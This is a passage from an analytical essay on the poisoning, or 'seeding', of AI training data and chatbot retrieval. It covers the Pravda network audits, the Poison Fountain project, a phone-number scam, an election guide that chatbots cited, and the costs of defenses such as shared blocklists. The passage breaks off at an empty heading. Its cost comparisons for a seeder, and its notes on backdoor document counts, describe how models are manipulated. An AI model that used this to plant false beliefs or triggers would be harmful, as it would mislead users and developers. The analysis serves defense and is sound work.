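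Defenders benefit from the same arithmetic, since an investigator who finds the manufacturer's sites can protect all ten developers. Suppose seeding costs each developer $50,000 a year in corrections and lost customers, finding the campaigns costs $200,000 a year, and an investigation prevents all the damage. The table is based on these assumptions, and the dollar figures are invented.

| Arrangement | Annual cost to each developer |
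|---|---|
| Nobody investigates | $50,000 |
| Each developer investigates separately | $200,000 |
| All ten share one investigation | $20,000 |
| Nine share one, and the tenth copies the results | $22,200 for the nine, nothing for the tenth |

No developer would spend $200,000 investigating alone to save $50,000. Together, they would save $500,000 for the same $200,000, so a shared investigation would pay for itself even if it prevented only 40% of the damage. But each developer does best if the others pay, and if enough of them wait, nobody investigates. A single large developer with $300,000 at stake would have reason to fund the whole investigation. However, the largest developers probably depend least on the archive, and paying would also help their competitors.

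Something like this waiting already happens. The Latvian company Tilde built its model from FineWeb2 and other ready-made corpora. *TildeOpen LLM* explains that Tilde did no crawling itself, so it relied on the corpora's compilers to check whether copyright holders had opted out. The compilers had not removed Russian propaganda, so Tilde built its own filter, and it knows of no earlier language model whose developers had done this. Common Crawl expects developers to do the filtering. Its director told Baack, "You have to do it at the point of use."

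### Matching a list is cheap

In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi searched 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents from 2013 to 2024 for 306 domains associated with the Pravda network. The search took 1,482 processor-hours, which would cost about $74 at the $0.05 an hour assumed earlier. It found nearly two million matching documents from 2024 alone.

Such searches have since become easier. Common Crawl's index of page addresses is now on Hugging Face, where anyone with a laptop can query a crawl of more than two billion pages without downloading them. According to a summary by Lantern, a 2025 study of Chinese censorship and language models also searched Common Crawl for 326 Chinese government and state media domains and found content from 325.

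The matches are only as reliable as the list of domains used to find them. More than two-thirds of Brandizzi's matches were in Ukrainian or Slovak (the analysis left out English to save computing time). Pravda, which means "truth," is also the name of a mainstream Slovak newspaper, and Ukrainska Pravda is a well-known independent news site, so some of the matches may be ordinary journalism. Brandizzi acknowledges that the domains also carry legitimate news, and classified only about 2.68% of the matches as hardcore propaganda. A developer who deleted every match would lose about 36 other documents for each piece of hardcore propaganda removed, though some of those might be milder propaganda.

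Brandizzi also found that in Nemotron, a corpus from the chipmaker Nvidia, the listed domains supplied 30 documents per million in the high-quality portion but two per million in the low-quality portion. Brandizzi suggests that quality filters may struggle to catch subtle propaganda. Much of this material may also have been competent news reporting, which a quality filter should keep.

Compiling an accurate list takes far more work than searching for the domains on it. Brandizzi's list came from DFRLab and the security company Recorded Future. The French government agency VIGINUM exposed more than 190 of the network's sites in February 2024, and several other organizations have since investigated it. Nobody has published the total cost, but if two analysts spent three months on such a list at $50 an hour, their time would cost about $50,000, nearly 700 times as much as the search. The list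 also needs constant updating because a seeder can register a new domain for about $12.

### What developers could share

**Blocklists.** The simplest scheme is a list of domains that each developer can choose to block. Email providers already do this with lists from Spamhaus, which has tracked spammers since 1998. AI developers share lists too, but for other purposes. RefinedWeb's developers, who built their corpus from Common Crawl, removed adult content using a list of 4.6 million addresses that the University of Toulouse maintains mainly to control internet use in schools.

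Labeling a page leaves it in the archive and lets each developer decide how to handle it. Common Crawl already has a tool for this, *cc-index-annotations*, which lets one organization make a table of labels that others can join to the index of pages or sites. One of its examples selects domains that Wikipedia's editors rate as reliable. *Announcing GneissWeb Annotations* (2025) reports that Common Crawl added quality and topic labels based on IBM's classifiers.

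Other shared labels describe the text or the links between sites. *propella-1* (2026) released more than three billion sets of document labels covering several major corpora. Common Crawl's *Web Graph Embeddings* (2026) describes each of 52.9 million sites with 128 numbers calculated from links alone. These numbers helped identify spam that an older method missed, and the main training run took about an hour on four H100 chips, or about $7 at the price used earlier. But the embeddings exclude sites with fewer than eight links, which were 81% of all sites and would probably include the kettle manufacturer's new domains.

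None of these labels identifies seeding. *CrediBench*, a public dataset built from Common Crawl for detecting unreliable domains, comes closer, but a paid kettle review could appear on a domain with no history of misinformation.

Developers could share evidence that a domain has changed hands, so that each developer could reset the domain's reputation. This evidence would fit naturally in Common Crawl's Host Index, a table with one row for every known site in each crawl (*Introducing the Host Index*, 2025). An investigator could add a column for lapsed registrations or sudden changes in a site's subject matter.

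A developer that discovers a campaign could send other developers an incident report with the campaign's domains, typical phrases and dates, and any effect measured in a model. This would help even developers that have finished training, because correcting a known belief is cheap. If one developer discovered the kettle claim, nine others could test their models for it and correct it.

Common Crawl announced no shared list or label for seeded text in 2025 or 2026, and it encourages companies to get into its archive. In 2025 it told businesses on its blog that being in AI training data was becoming as important as search rankings once were, and in 2026 it published a free guide for marketers on staying visible to crawlers. Common Crawl could still label deceptive sites, but it is unlikely to oppose commercial seeding in general.

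Someone other than Common Crawl could run the shared defense. Baack recommended that AI developers create or support independent organizations to filter Common Crawl openly and keep the filters up to date. The makers of the popular filtered versions had built them for their own models and had not revised their methods afterward. Anyone can supply Common Crawl's label tables, so such an organization would not have to persuade Common Crawl to change what it collects.

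### The case against pooling

If developers all rely on one shared filter, they can all miss the same campaign. Suppose ten developers have separate filters, each with an independent 10% chance of missing a campaign. On average, one developer will miss it, and the chance that all ten do is one in ten billion. If they instead rely on one shared filter with the same 10% chance, the average is still one, but there is a 10% chance that all ten miss it. If they keep their own filters and add the shared one, and its misses are independent of theirs, the average falls to 0.1. Pooling works much better as an addition to developers' own filters than as a replacement for them.

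Seeders can also study a public filter. Search marketers already use the rankings that guide Common Crawl's crawler, according to a post by Common Crawl. The kettle manufacturer could use a public blocklist to see which of its sites to abandon. The investigators could publish the domains but keep their detection methods secret, though outsiders would then find it harder to check for mistakes. But a seeder who moves to new domains still loses the value of the pages already archived under the old ones.

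**Developers will disagree about what to remove.** Tilde blocked Russian outlets that the European Union had sanctioned, along with sites that Latvia's media regulator had restricted, and considers this a legal obligation. Those rules don't apply to a developer that operates only in the United States. Tilde then sorted the remaining Russian text into 200 groups by subject and deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents, and the company admits it may have lost social and cultural nuance. A developer that wanted Russian discussion of those subjects would not want Common Crawl to make the same deletions.

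Labels can reduce such disputes by stating a fact instead of a verdict. "Restricted by Latvia's media regulator in 2024" is easier to check than "propaganda," and a developer who distrusts that regulator can ignore it. But no developer is required to act on a label. Playwire's *Common Crawl Is an AI Training Pipeline* describes a similar complaint from news publishers that Common Crawl's registry of opted-out sites includes no instruction to leave those sites out of training and has no means of enforcement.

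**Site owners who object to being listed could sue the organization that publishes the list.** In 2006 the marketing company e360 Insight won an $11.7 million default judgment against Spamhaus for listing it. Courts eventually reduced the award to $3, but the case lasted until 2011. An organization the size of Common Crawl would struggle to afford such a case.

*US Publishers Demand Common Crawl Stop Scraping Their Content*, in Search Engine Journal, reports that the publishers' trade group DCN has objected in a letter to Common Crawl's stored archive as well as its future crawling. It also cites a survey in which 79 of 100 news sites blocked at least one AI training crawler. If honest publishers leave while seeders stay, seeded text will make up a larger share of what remains. The kettle manufacturer in the earlier example needed 222 articles to supply a tenth of the text on its subject,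 but would need only 111 if half of the 2,000 competing articles disappeared. Common Crawl cites a 2025 paper which found that respecting such opt-outs barely affects a model's general knowledge, but a test of general knowledge could easily miss a change in the opinions a model expresses about kettles.

**Deleting pages would damage the archive.** Researchers use Common Crawl to study misinformation, hate speech and spam, and neither Brandizzi nor DFRLab could have measured propaganda in an archive that had removed it. Deletion is also impractical because, as Skrenta (2025) explains in *Setting the Record Straight*, Common Crawl can't edit published archive files without breaking their integrity. It responds to removal requests by leaving pages out of later crawls and hiding them in its search tools. An investigation described in PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies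 despite publisher objections* found no sign that anyone had modified the content files since 2016. Labeling is therefore the realistic option for text already in the archive.

Labels for individual archived pages would not protect a developer that trains on its own crawl, which may include pages Common Crawl never fetched. Labels for whole domains would still work, because a kettle site has the same domain in every crawl. Frontier labs could therefore use a public list of domains without contributing to it or revealing anything about their data.

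That makes a domain list valuable to more developers but doesn't get anyone to pay for it. Restricting the list to paying members would stop others from copying it, but would also keep it from the small developers that DFRLab considers most exposed. A sliding fee could help them join. If two large laboratories paid $80,000 each toward the $200,000 investigation, the ten small developers would owe $4,000 each.

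## Can seeders be cut off from money, as spammers were?

A shared blocklist can force a seeder to abandon its domains, but new ones cost only about $12 each. Email spammers adapted to similar pressure for years. When mail providers blocked known senders, spammers switched to botnets, networks of computers infected with malware. When filters began recognizing common messages, spammers varied the wording of each one. In *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues judged that this contest had changed spammers' methods without greatly reducing spam. They and other researchers then studied how spam makes money and found a weakness that better filters could not have exploited.

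### One sale per 12 million emails

Kanich and colleagues measured sales from spam by infiltrating Storm, a large botnet. Its operators sent instructions through infected computers that acted as relays. The researchers ran eight relays of their own and changed the links in some of the spam so that anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the spammers' website.

Over 26 days in 2008, the altered pharmacy emails went to nearly 350 million addresses and produced 28 sales, or one per 12 million emails. The researchers' site took no payment, and they counted a sale when a visitor tried to buy something. The table shows the equivalent figures per million emails. Most spammers worked on commission for an online store, and the table assumes the spammer keeps half the revenue.

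| Per million pharmacy emails | Amount |
|---|---|
| Sales | 0.08 |
| Revenue | $7.86 |
| Spammer's half | $3.93 |
| Market price of sending them | Just under $80 |

Sending the emails at the market price would have cost about 20 times what they earned. Storm kept sending them, so the researchers suspected that its operators were sending the pharmacy spam themselves, at little extra cost. They estimated that the whole botnet's pharmacy spam would bring in about $3.5 million a year, a rough figure extrapolated from 28 sales and about 1.5% of the botnet. Still, they suggested that spammers' profit margins might be thin enough for new defenses to hurt them.

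### A few banks

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the defenses that would hurt spammers most. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from three months of spam, visited the sites and made more than 100 purchases. One email advertising Viagra led to a domain from a Russian registrar, a web server in Brazil and a payment page in Turkey. A bank in Azerbaijan took the money, and the pills came from India.

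Spammers could choose from many domains and servers but few banks. According to Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011), banks in Azerbaijan, Latvia, and St. Kitts and Nevis handled payment for 95% of the drugs, replica luxury goods and counterfeit software that spam advertised. Payment was a chokepoint, meaning a service that many abusers depend on and few providers supply. Cutting off such a service hurts all the abusers who depend on it.

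*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) explains why spammers couldn't easily switch banks. A merchant's bank is liable when customers dispute a charge, so many banks refuse risky businesses. Those that accept them charge high fees and commonly hold back 10% of revenue for three to six months to cover losses. If a store took in $500,000 a month, a bank that held back 10% for six months would have $300,000 of its money, which the store could lose along with its account. Finding a new bank could also take weeks, whereas a spammer could replace a domain in minutes for a few dollars.

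Two changes made it easier to attack these accounts. In June 2011, Visa classified online pharmacies as high-risk and raised fines for banks that processed illegal sales. Brand owners and card networks also agreed on a faster way to handle complaints. A software company could buy a counterfeit copy of its own product and send the evidence to the card network, which would identify the seller's bank and demand action.

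McCoy and colleagues followed 40 store networks over two years. When brand owners persistently pursued sellers of counterfeit software, sales paid for by card collapsed. Less careful efforts against pharmacies closed some store networks and pushed others toward riskier ways of taking payment. Fewer orders were completed, but many pharmacies survived. The study measured sellers' access to payments, so it doesn't show how much the total volume of spam fell.

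### The argument and its premises

The case for cutting off spammers' money, and the reason it may not work on seeders, can be set out as follows:

1. Spammers need sales.
2. Sales need payment services.
3. Few providers will serve spammers, and replacing one is slow and expensive.
4. Cutting off those providers therefore hurts many spammers at once.
5. Ideological seeders need no sales, so cutting off payments can't stop them.

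Pharmacy spam depended on sales, but not all spam did. Storm also sent fake greeting cards to infect more computers. About one in 226,000 of those emails led someone to run the researchers' harmless substitute for the malware, 55 times the rate of pharmacy sales. Other spammers promoted obscure stocks they already owned and profited when the price rose. Neither scheme required a bank that would accept payments from victims.

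Spammers who sold something did need payment services. At one large online pharmacy, more than 95% of revenue came through card networks. Few banks were willing to serve such sellers, because the goods were illegal or the sellers were likely to cause disputes. Virus Bulletin warned that closing the three banks would not end spam, since spammers had recovered from severe setbacks before.

Most commercial seeders don't face that shortage. The kettle manufacturer needs sales and takes cards, but almost any bank will accept it because it sells real kettles. Visa's rules targeted unlawful sales, and publishing 13,000 flattering articles doesn't make the sale of a kettle unlawful. A consumer protection agency might object if the manufacturer passed the articles off as independent reviews, but that is a dispute about advertising, and the manufacturer could pay a fine and stay in business. Cutting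 off payments therefore fails against many seeders who seek profit, as well as those who don't.

The spam researchers suggested that Visa and Mastercard could refuse payments to known spammers' banks, as they already did for some online gambling. Discover's *How to stop spammers* noted that even this raised civil liberties concerns. Extending it to political seeders would raise much greater ones, because card networks would have to judge whose opinions were propaganda.

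### A scam that still needs a phone

Payment controls are more promising against fraud. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские эксперты* (September 2026) describes a campaign that Israeli security researchers named Dark Sourcery. Scammers published posts, PDFs, reviews and fake support pages containing false contact details for 374 well-known brands, including Delta, Lufthansa and Wells Fargo. ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI search summaries sometimes gave users these details as the companies' own. Someone who wanted to change a flight could reach a fake call center that asked for card details or charged far more than the airline would.

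This campaign works through retrieval. A scammer would gain less from getting a model to learn the false details in training. Olmo 3, for example, came out almost a year after its data cutoff, and a phone number could easily have been disconnected by then.

The phone number is also a weak point. If 1,000 pages carry the same number, a phone company can make all of them useless by disconnecting it. The scammers can publish 1,000 new pages, but the old ones will keep sending people to a dead line and may compete with the new ones in search results. A seeded opinion doesn't have this weakness, because it works without anyone having to contact the seeder.

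Cutting off card payments could stop some seeders, but not all. A call center that overcharges customers needs a merchant account to accept their cards. An airline could call the fake number, pay with a test card and complain to the card network, much as software companies did in 2011. But a call center that only collects card details can sell them or use them elsewhere, so it may not need a merchant account.

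Neither Google nor OpenAI took responsibility for fixing the problem. According to NEWSru.co.il, Google told the researchers that this kind of misinformation fell outside its program for reporting security flaws. OpenAI closed their report because the results weren't consistently reproducible. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) gives the example of Lufthansa, which has to deal with a fake call center in its name. Impersonated brands may have the strongest reason to act, as brands did against counterfeit software.

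### Seeders with nothing to sell

Poison Fountain, which launched in January 2026, has no customers to lose. It offers website owners links they can hide in their pages, which lead crawlers to a practically endless supply of faulty training text. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, quotes the project's stated aim: "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems." The Register's original report relied on an unnamed source who said the project's members worked for major American AI companies. The source argued that regulation could not stop a technology already available worldwide, and called Poison Fountain a weapon.

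Members of Reddit's data-poisoning community contribute posts instead. In June 2026, they falsely wrote that Donald Trump had died of rabies after the vice president bit him. AdNews reported that DuckDuckGo's AI search summary then stated for a time that he had died of rabies on June 7. Like Dark Sourcery, the posts succeeded through retrieval, and DuckDuckGo appears to have corrected the summary. The incident doesn't show that the community has changed any model through training.

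Neither project sells anything or appears to need paid staff, so the premise that ideological seeders need no sales holds in these cases. But these seeders still depend on other things, as do state-funded campaigns.

| What a seeder may need | Who can take it away | How easily the seeder can replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Domains | Registrars and courts | Easily, for about $12 each |
| Hosting | Hosting companies | Easily, since some hosts ignore complaints for a higher fee |
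| AI model accounts | AI companies | Easily, since downloadable models can write the text |
| Platform accounts | Platforms | New accounts cost cents, but old ones cost more |
| Staff and contractors | The sponsor, or governments through sanctions | With difficulty, if they are skilled |
| Volunteers | The volunteers themselves | With difficulty, once they lose interest |
| Proof of results | Developers who correct their models | With difficulty, if the correction works |

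Most of the services in the table have many suppliers, so none is a chokepoint like the three banks. Levchenko and colleagues described registrars who seemed indifferent to complaints and hosts who charged extra to resist them. Poison Fountain may be easier to disrupt than a scattered campaign, because one project supplies text to many websites. Shutting down its server would interrupt all of them, at least until its members found another host. If the members do work for AI companies, they also need to stay anonymous, because their employers could fire them.

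Volunteers need a reason to continue. The rabies hoax probably gave them one, because anyone could check DuckDuckGo and see that it had worked. A volunteer who hopes to change a model's training has to wait months or years, and even then can't easily tell whether the posts made a difference. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes the hope that enough bad data would make chatbots too frustrating to trust. That hope may be hard to sustain if new models keep getting better. But some members may post mainly because it is funny, and they could continue even if no model gets worse.

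Seeding contractors have a similar problem with their sponsors. A contractor can count the articles it published, but to prove that they worked, it has to show that a model changed. If the developer corrects the seeded claim, the contractor loses that proof and may lose its next contract. Critics can accidentally give it other evidence by announcing, in a news story for example, that chatbots worldwide now repeat a campaign's claims. The contractor can show that story to its sponsor whether or not it is true.

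### Sanctions, disclosure and bans

Governments and companies have already tried to cut off some of these supports. In March 2024, the US Treasury sanctioned Social Design Agency and Structura, two Russian companies behind Doppelgänger, the operation whose Reliable Russian News site came up earlier. The operation continued, and in September the Justice Department seized 32 of its domains.

Sanctions posed little threat to the companies' main income, because the Russian government could still pay them, but mainly made it riskier for American registrars, hosts and banks to serve them. Replacing all 32 seized domains would cost about $384. The loss would be larger if the domains were old or had strong links. Seizing a domain doesn't remove pages that Common Crawl has already archived.

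Sanctions can still help developers decide what to filter. Tilde, for example, removed outlets under European Union sanctions from its training data. In such cases a government has already identified the source, and the developer has a public reason for excluding it. Sanctions won't help against a volunteer community, which has no company to sanction and may not be breaking any law.

**Disclosure law** reveals who is paying. The US Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people who do political work in the United States for foreign governments to register, file their contracts and label their material. This is why Clock Tower X's contract with Israel is public and its websites carry notices. A developer could use these filings to find seeded sites at almost no cost.

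But a notice at the bottom of a page may not reach the model, because text extraction removes footers while keeping the article above them. Covert operations are also unlikely to register, and people who seed for free have no contract to disclose, so disclosure works best against seeders who already obey the law.

**Account bans** cut off access to AI models rather than money. In May 2025, The Hacker News reported that Anthropic had found unknown actors using Claude to run more than 100 fake political personas. An AI company that finds such an operation can close the accounts involved, and it may learn more about the campaign from its own records than from the published posts. The operators can move to another model, though.

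Bans also become less effective unless platforms keep enforcing them. After Twitter acted against the sellers that Thomas and colleagues studied, 90% of newly bought accounts were already suspended when they arrived, but within two weeks that share fell to 50%. If Reddit banned its poisoning community, some members would probably regroup elsewhere, and the publicity could bring in new ones.

### No income, no growth

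A seeder with no sales is hard to bankrupt but has no profits to reinvest. If the kettle manufacturer earns $10 on each kettle, its $18,000 campaign pays for itself after 1,800 extra sales. Profits from further sales can pay for a larger campaign. A volunteer community that succeeds gets only attention, which may attract more volunteers but doesn't pay for aged domains or strong links.

If 1% of the Reddit community's 46,000 followers each published one 1,680-token document a week, they would publish about 24,000 documents in a year. At the kettle example's 5% inclusion rate, about 1,200 of these would reach a corpus. Supplying 0.001% of a 15-trillion-token corpus would take about 34,000 people, or three-quarters of the followers, publishing weekly for a year. Members of most online communities contribute far less than that.

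Software can write the documents, but volunteers still have to get them crawled, and producing more text is of little use if not much of it gets archived. Zhang and colleagues found only 14 Poison Fountain documents in Common Crawl, although their search could have missed others.

Depriving seeders of income protects developers much less against backdoors. If 250 documents are enough, one determined person could pay the $5,000 out of savings. The Reddit community's 1,200 documents would also exceed that number, but they would need to pair the same trigger with the same response, which takes more coordination than posting jokes about rabies.

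State-funded seeders don't need sales, so their budgets aren't limited by what customers spend. Ynetnews' *From Russia to Iran* describes security experts' warnings that both countries are trying to manipulate chatbots, with Russia's Pravda network as an example. A spammer had to stop when the emails cost more than they earned, but a government can keep paying for as long as officials think the campaign is worthwhile. Israel's $46.5 million contract with Clock Tower X is about 13 times the yearly revenue that Kanich and colleagues estimated for Storm's pharmacy spam.

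## Is it cheaper to influence what a model looks up or what it learns?

Some seeders aim at retrieval instead of training. The table compares the two targets.

| | Page for retrieval | Text for training |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Days or weeks | Often a year or more |
| Certainty | The seeder can see whether chatbots use the page | Crawling, filtering and post-training can each cancel the effect |
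| Feedback | Ask a chatbot today | Wait for a new model, then guess at the cause |
| Persistence | Until the page is blocked or outranked | Can last as long as the model is in use |
| Reach | Only answers that involve a search | Any use of any model trained on the text |
| Removal | Block the address | Correct or retrain the model |

The Pravda network shows how short the delay can be for retrieval. In NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), Sadeghi and Blachez describe a chatbot that was asked whether Ukrainian soldiers had burned an effigy of Donald Trump. It said they had, citing a Pravda article dated February 20, 2025. The report came out on March 6, so the false story went from website to chatbot in two weeks at most.

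### Two audits of the same network

Pravda publishes roughly 3.6 million articles a year on about 150 sites, using material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Few people read the sites; one of the English ones averaged 955 visitors a month.

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It used three prompts for each claim: one neutral, one written as if the claim were true, and one meant to get the chatbot to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for evading its safeguards. The chatbots repeated the claim in 34% of the 450 answers, refuted it in 48% and did neither in 18%.

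Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found that chatbots repeated false claims much less often. On April 22, 2025, they put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. Five came from NewsGuard, three concerned widely debunked claims, and five closely matched obscure stories on Pravda sites. They gave each chatbot every prompt four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported the false claim.

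The audits scored answers differently. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated a claim with only a caveat urging caution, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. An answer that described "conflicting reports" could therefore count as misinformation for NewsGuard but not for Alyukov and colleagues. The results were closer on a simpler measure, how often answers linked to Pravda sites, at 12% for NewsGuard and 8% for Alyukov and colleagues.

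The results also depended on which chatbots were tested. In the second audit, Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported false claims, and Copilot gave almost all of those that cited Pravda. NewsGuard tested six other chatbots but did not publish separate results for each.

NewsGuard's result may also be weaker evidence about Pravda than its headline suggests. In an earlier NewsGuard test, in July 2024, chatbots repeated claims from a different Russian operation, Storm-1516, 32% of the time. The two rates may be similar partly because of how NewsGuard writes prompts and scores answers. The company also has a commercial interest, since it sells AI developers data for blocking false claims.

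Neither audit shows that Pravda has changed a model through training. The chatbots could search the web, and a citation is evidence of retrieval.

### What later audits found

Later audits covered different claims. According to InternetUA (July 2026), the think tank Demos tested claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian organization. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude and a Mistral model on subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover. The largest audit, described in Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), used software to generate 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from ordinary news about Ukraine, and put them to five models.

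| Audit | Answers | Share that repeated or supported Kremlin claims |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 450 | 34% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, October 2025 | 416 | 5% |
| Demos, July 2026 | 3,000 | About 17% |
| GDI, October 2026 | 256 | About 70% |
| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | Nearly 90,000 | Under 10% on propaganda themes, lower on ordinary questions |

These percentages don't show a trend, because each audit defined repetition differently. GDI counted an answer as repetition even if it went on to cast doubt on the claim. Mistral presented the claim as true in 48% of the answers that repeated it (about 34% of all its answers), and Claude did so in 28% (about 20% of all its answers).

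Greene and Shapiro give the best guide to what someone asking about Ukraine would normally see, because they asked far more questions and included ordinary ones. GDI's audit is a better guide to what a seeder can achieve on a subject that almost nobody else covers.

Pravda itself seems to be a minor source. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) examined 300 answers about the war for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue. Russian state-attributed sources appeared in 18% of them, but only two links in the set led to Pravda. The wording of the question had a large effect on how often such sources appeared, from 11% of the time for neutral questions to 24% for questions demanding support for a pro-Russian view.

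A larger study, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), found the same about Pravda. It collected 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants during Latvia's parliamentary election. Of the citations to sources owned or influenced by hostile states, 1% went to Pravda and most of the rest went to openly Russian state media and institutions. Pravda's millions of articles on obscure sites have apparently received fewer citations than established outlets get under their own names.

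### Gaps in coverage

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda citations to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. All 34 citations came from the narrow prompts, 14 from NewsGuard's and 20 from those matched to obscure Pravda stories. Prompts about the three widely debunked claims produced none in 96 answers. The researchers argue that if Pravda had influenced chatbots broadly, its sites would have turned up for all kinds of prompts.

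That is good evidence against broad influence, but a data void doesn't rule out deliberate seeding, because a seeder can create one by inventing an event. GDI asked whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it says had not happened. Honest reporters had no reason to cover a capture that never took place, so the reports came from Russian sources. Mistral sometimes answered that the village had fallen and sometimes that there was no evidence of it.

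Alyukov and colleagues doubt that Pravda targets such gaps in coverage, because it republishes pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media cover the subject. But a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many gaps without targeting them. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) also blames poor coverage, so the two sides disagree less about the mechanism than about how often it matters.

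The Latvian study complicates this explanation. Hostile-state sources appeared most often on well-documented subjects, and the answers were generally factual. These sources appeared in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. People searching in Russian may face an abundance of state media more than a shortage of coverage. This fits the training experiments in which a seeder's share of the text on a subject mattered. However, citing state media for a true fact is much less harmful than repeating a lie.

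Blocking a site is quick but may not stop a chatbot from repeating the site's claims. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude from its searches. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for only one with it. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim barely differed, at 10 and 13 of 34. Sadeghi reports that by May 2025 some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda but still repeated Russian claims they found elsewhere.

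Publishing reliable text on the subject may work better, but nobody can prepare a correction for every event a seeder might invent. A chatbot can at least tell users when it finds no independent confirmation, as Claude did in one answer about Volnoye. When Claude repeated a contested claim, it flagged or contradicted the claim 60% of the time, compared with 20% for Mistral.

### One man's election guide

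A seeder can get chatbots to cite its site without a government's budget. The Ballot Brief is a largely AI-written guide to the 2026 US elections, run by Ben Torres Ezrick, a former chief marketing officer of the video service Rumble. Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, quotes the results of tests that Ian Duncan and Kevin Schaul of the Washington Post published on October 30. ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its answers to election questions, and Microsoft's Copilot in 75%. Claude relied on established nonprofit voter guides in the first round of tests but frequently linked to the Ballot Brief in the second.

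The Ballot Brief credited Senator Jon Husted with supporting a bill that had passed before he took office, and Copilot repeated the error. This suggests that the site sometimes shaped the answers, which a citation alone doesn't prove. The Post found other mistakes, including a profile that merged two California candidates named Robert Garcia. The tests did not measure whether the site changed anyone's vote or made the answers more partisan.

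Influencing one chatbot doesn't guarantee influence over another. Huo (2026) reports in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* that ChatGPT picked up sites of unknown origin that targeted key House races, while Google's products avoided promoting them.

Developers can also supply a better source. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes how the company built official information on registration, deadlines and polling places into ChatGPT before the midterms. That information is limited to a short list of facts that election officials already maintain, so it would not have corrected the Ballot Brief's account of Husted's record.

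### The seeder's feedback problem

The owner of a site like the Ballot Brief can ask ChatGPT an election question, see which pages it cites, and revise the site that afternoon. Someone who seeds training data with articles has to wait for a new model and then work out whether the articles had any effect.

Suppose the kettle manufacturer's campaign raises a model's preference for its kettle from 50% to 52.3%, the effect left after post-training in the earlier example. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, the manufacturer would need about 7,400 independent answers from the new model and as many from a comparison model. Collecting them would be fairly cheap, but the right comparison is a copy of the new model trained without the manufacturer's articles, which only the developer could make. The previous model differs in too many other ways to be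 a good substitute.

Search can make the result even harder to interpret, because a chatbot may find the same articles online. A missing citation doesn't rule out a search, since GDI found that Claude searched in two ways, only one of which produced citations.

Outside researchers face the same problem. Maristany de las Casas writes that they can't tell whether large-scale seeding of training data is happening, because their access to data is limited. That leaves room for exaggeration, and Alyukov and colleagues note that Kremlin campaigns often overstate their influence, partly to justify their budgets.

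### What the kettle manufacturer would pay

The best controlled evidence on tailoring pages for AI answers is the Cornell experiment, in which adding about 13 words to a popular page put an invented product or service into 22–37% of reports. The manufacturer can't count on such a popular page, so suppose it buys ten guest posts at the average price of $295, for a total of $2,950, and they change 5% of the answers that involve a search. Suppose also that its training campaign costs $18,000 and changes 2.3% of the answers that don't involve a search, and that people ask a million questions a year about which kettle to buy. Apart from the price of a guest post and the 2.3%, the figures in this example are invented.

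| Share of questions that lead to a search | Retrieval, cost per changed answer | Training, cost per changed answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0.12 | $1.57 |
| 10% | $0.59 | $0.87 |
| 5% | $1.18 | $0.82 |

Influencing retrieval is cheaper unless fewer than about 7% of the questions lead to a search. This comparison favors training because it assumes that every chatbot learned from the articles and that a shift in preference carries over fully into recommendations. Larger models trained on similar claims in ordinary prose kept almost none of the effect after post-training. If that happened here, the $18,000 would buy almost nothing. Training would compare better if the effect lasted for several years or carried over into answers that involve a search.

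Feedback also makes spending on retrieval less risky. The manufacturer can buy one guest post, test it, and keep the other $2,655 if chatbots don't use it. With a training campaign, it has to pay before it can see any result.

### One page, two chances

A seeder can often try both with the same page. A page published for search engines may also end up in Common Crawl, as tens of thousands of Pravda articles have, so a campaign that pays for itself through retrieval also gets a chance to influence training at no extra cost.

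Retrieved claims can also spread to sources that developers value more. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found 1,907 links to Pravda sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages, nearly 80% of them in the Russian and Ukrainian editions. Text extraction usually discards the link, but the sentence it supports can enter a corpus as Wikipedia text. Sadeghi reports that Russian and Chinese state media have quoted chatbots' answers to support unproven stories. Those articles could enter a later crawl, although nobody has measured how much text reaches training data this way.

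Rare subjects are the cheapest place to influence both what a model learns and what it looks up, because a few articles can supply a large share of the text on the subject, and one of them may be the best match for a search. However, few people ask about such subjects.

Influencing what a model looks up can still conflict with influencing what it learns. A few well-placed pages can affect retrieval, while shifting a belief through training may take hundreds of different articles. Pages that chatbots cite also attract attention. Journalists could find the Ballot Brief because chatbots named it in their answers, and a developer that reads such a story can remove the site from both its search results and its next training corpus. A seeder that cares mainly about training may therefore prefer pages that no chatbot cites.

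### When training is still the better choice

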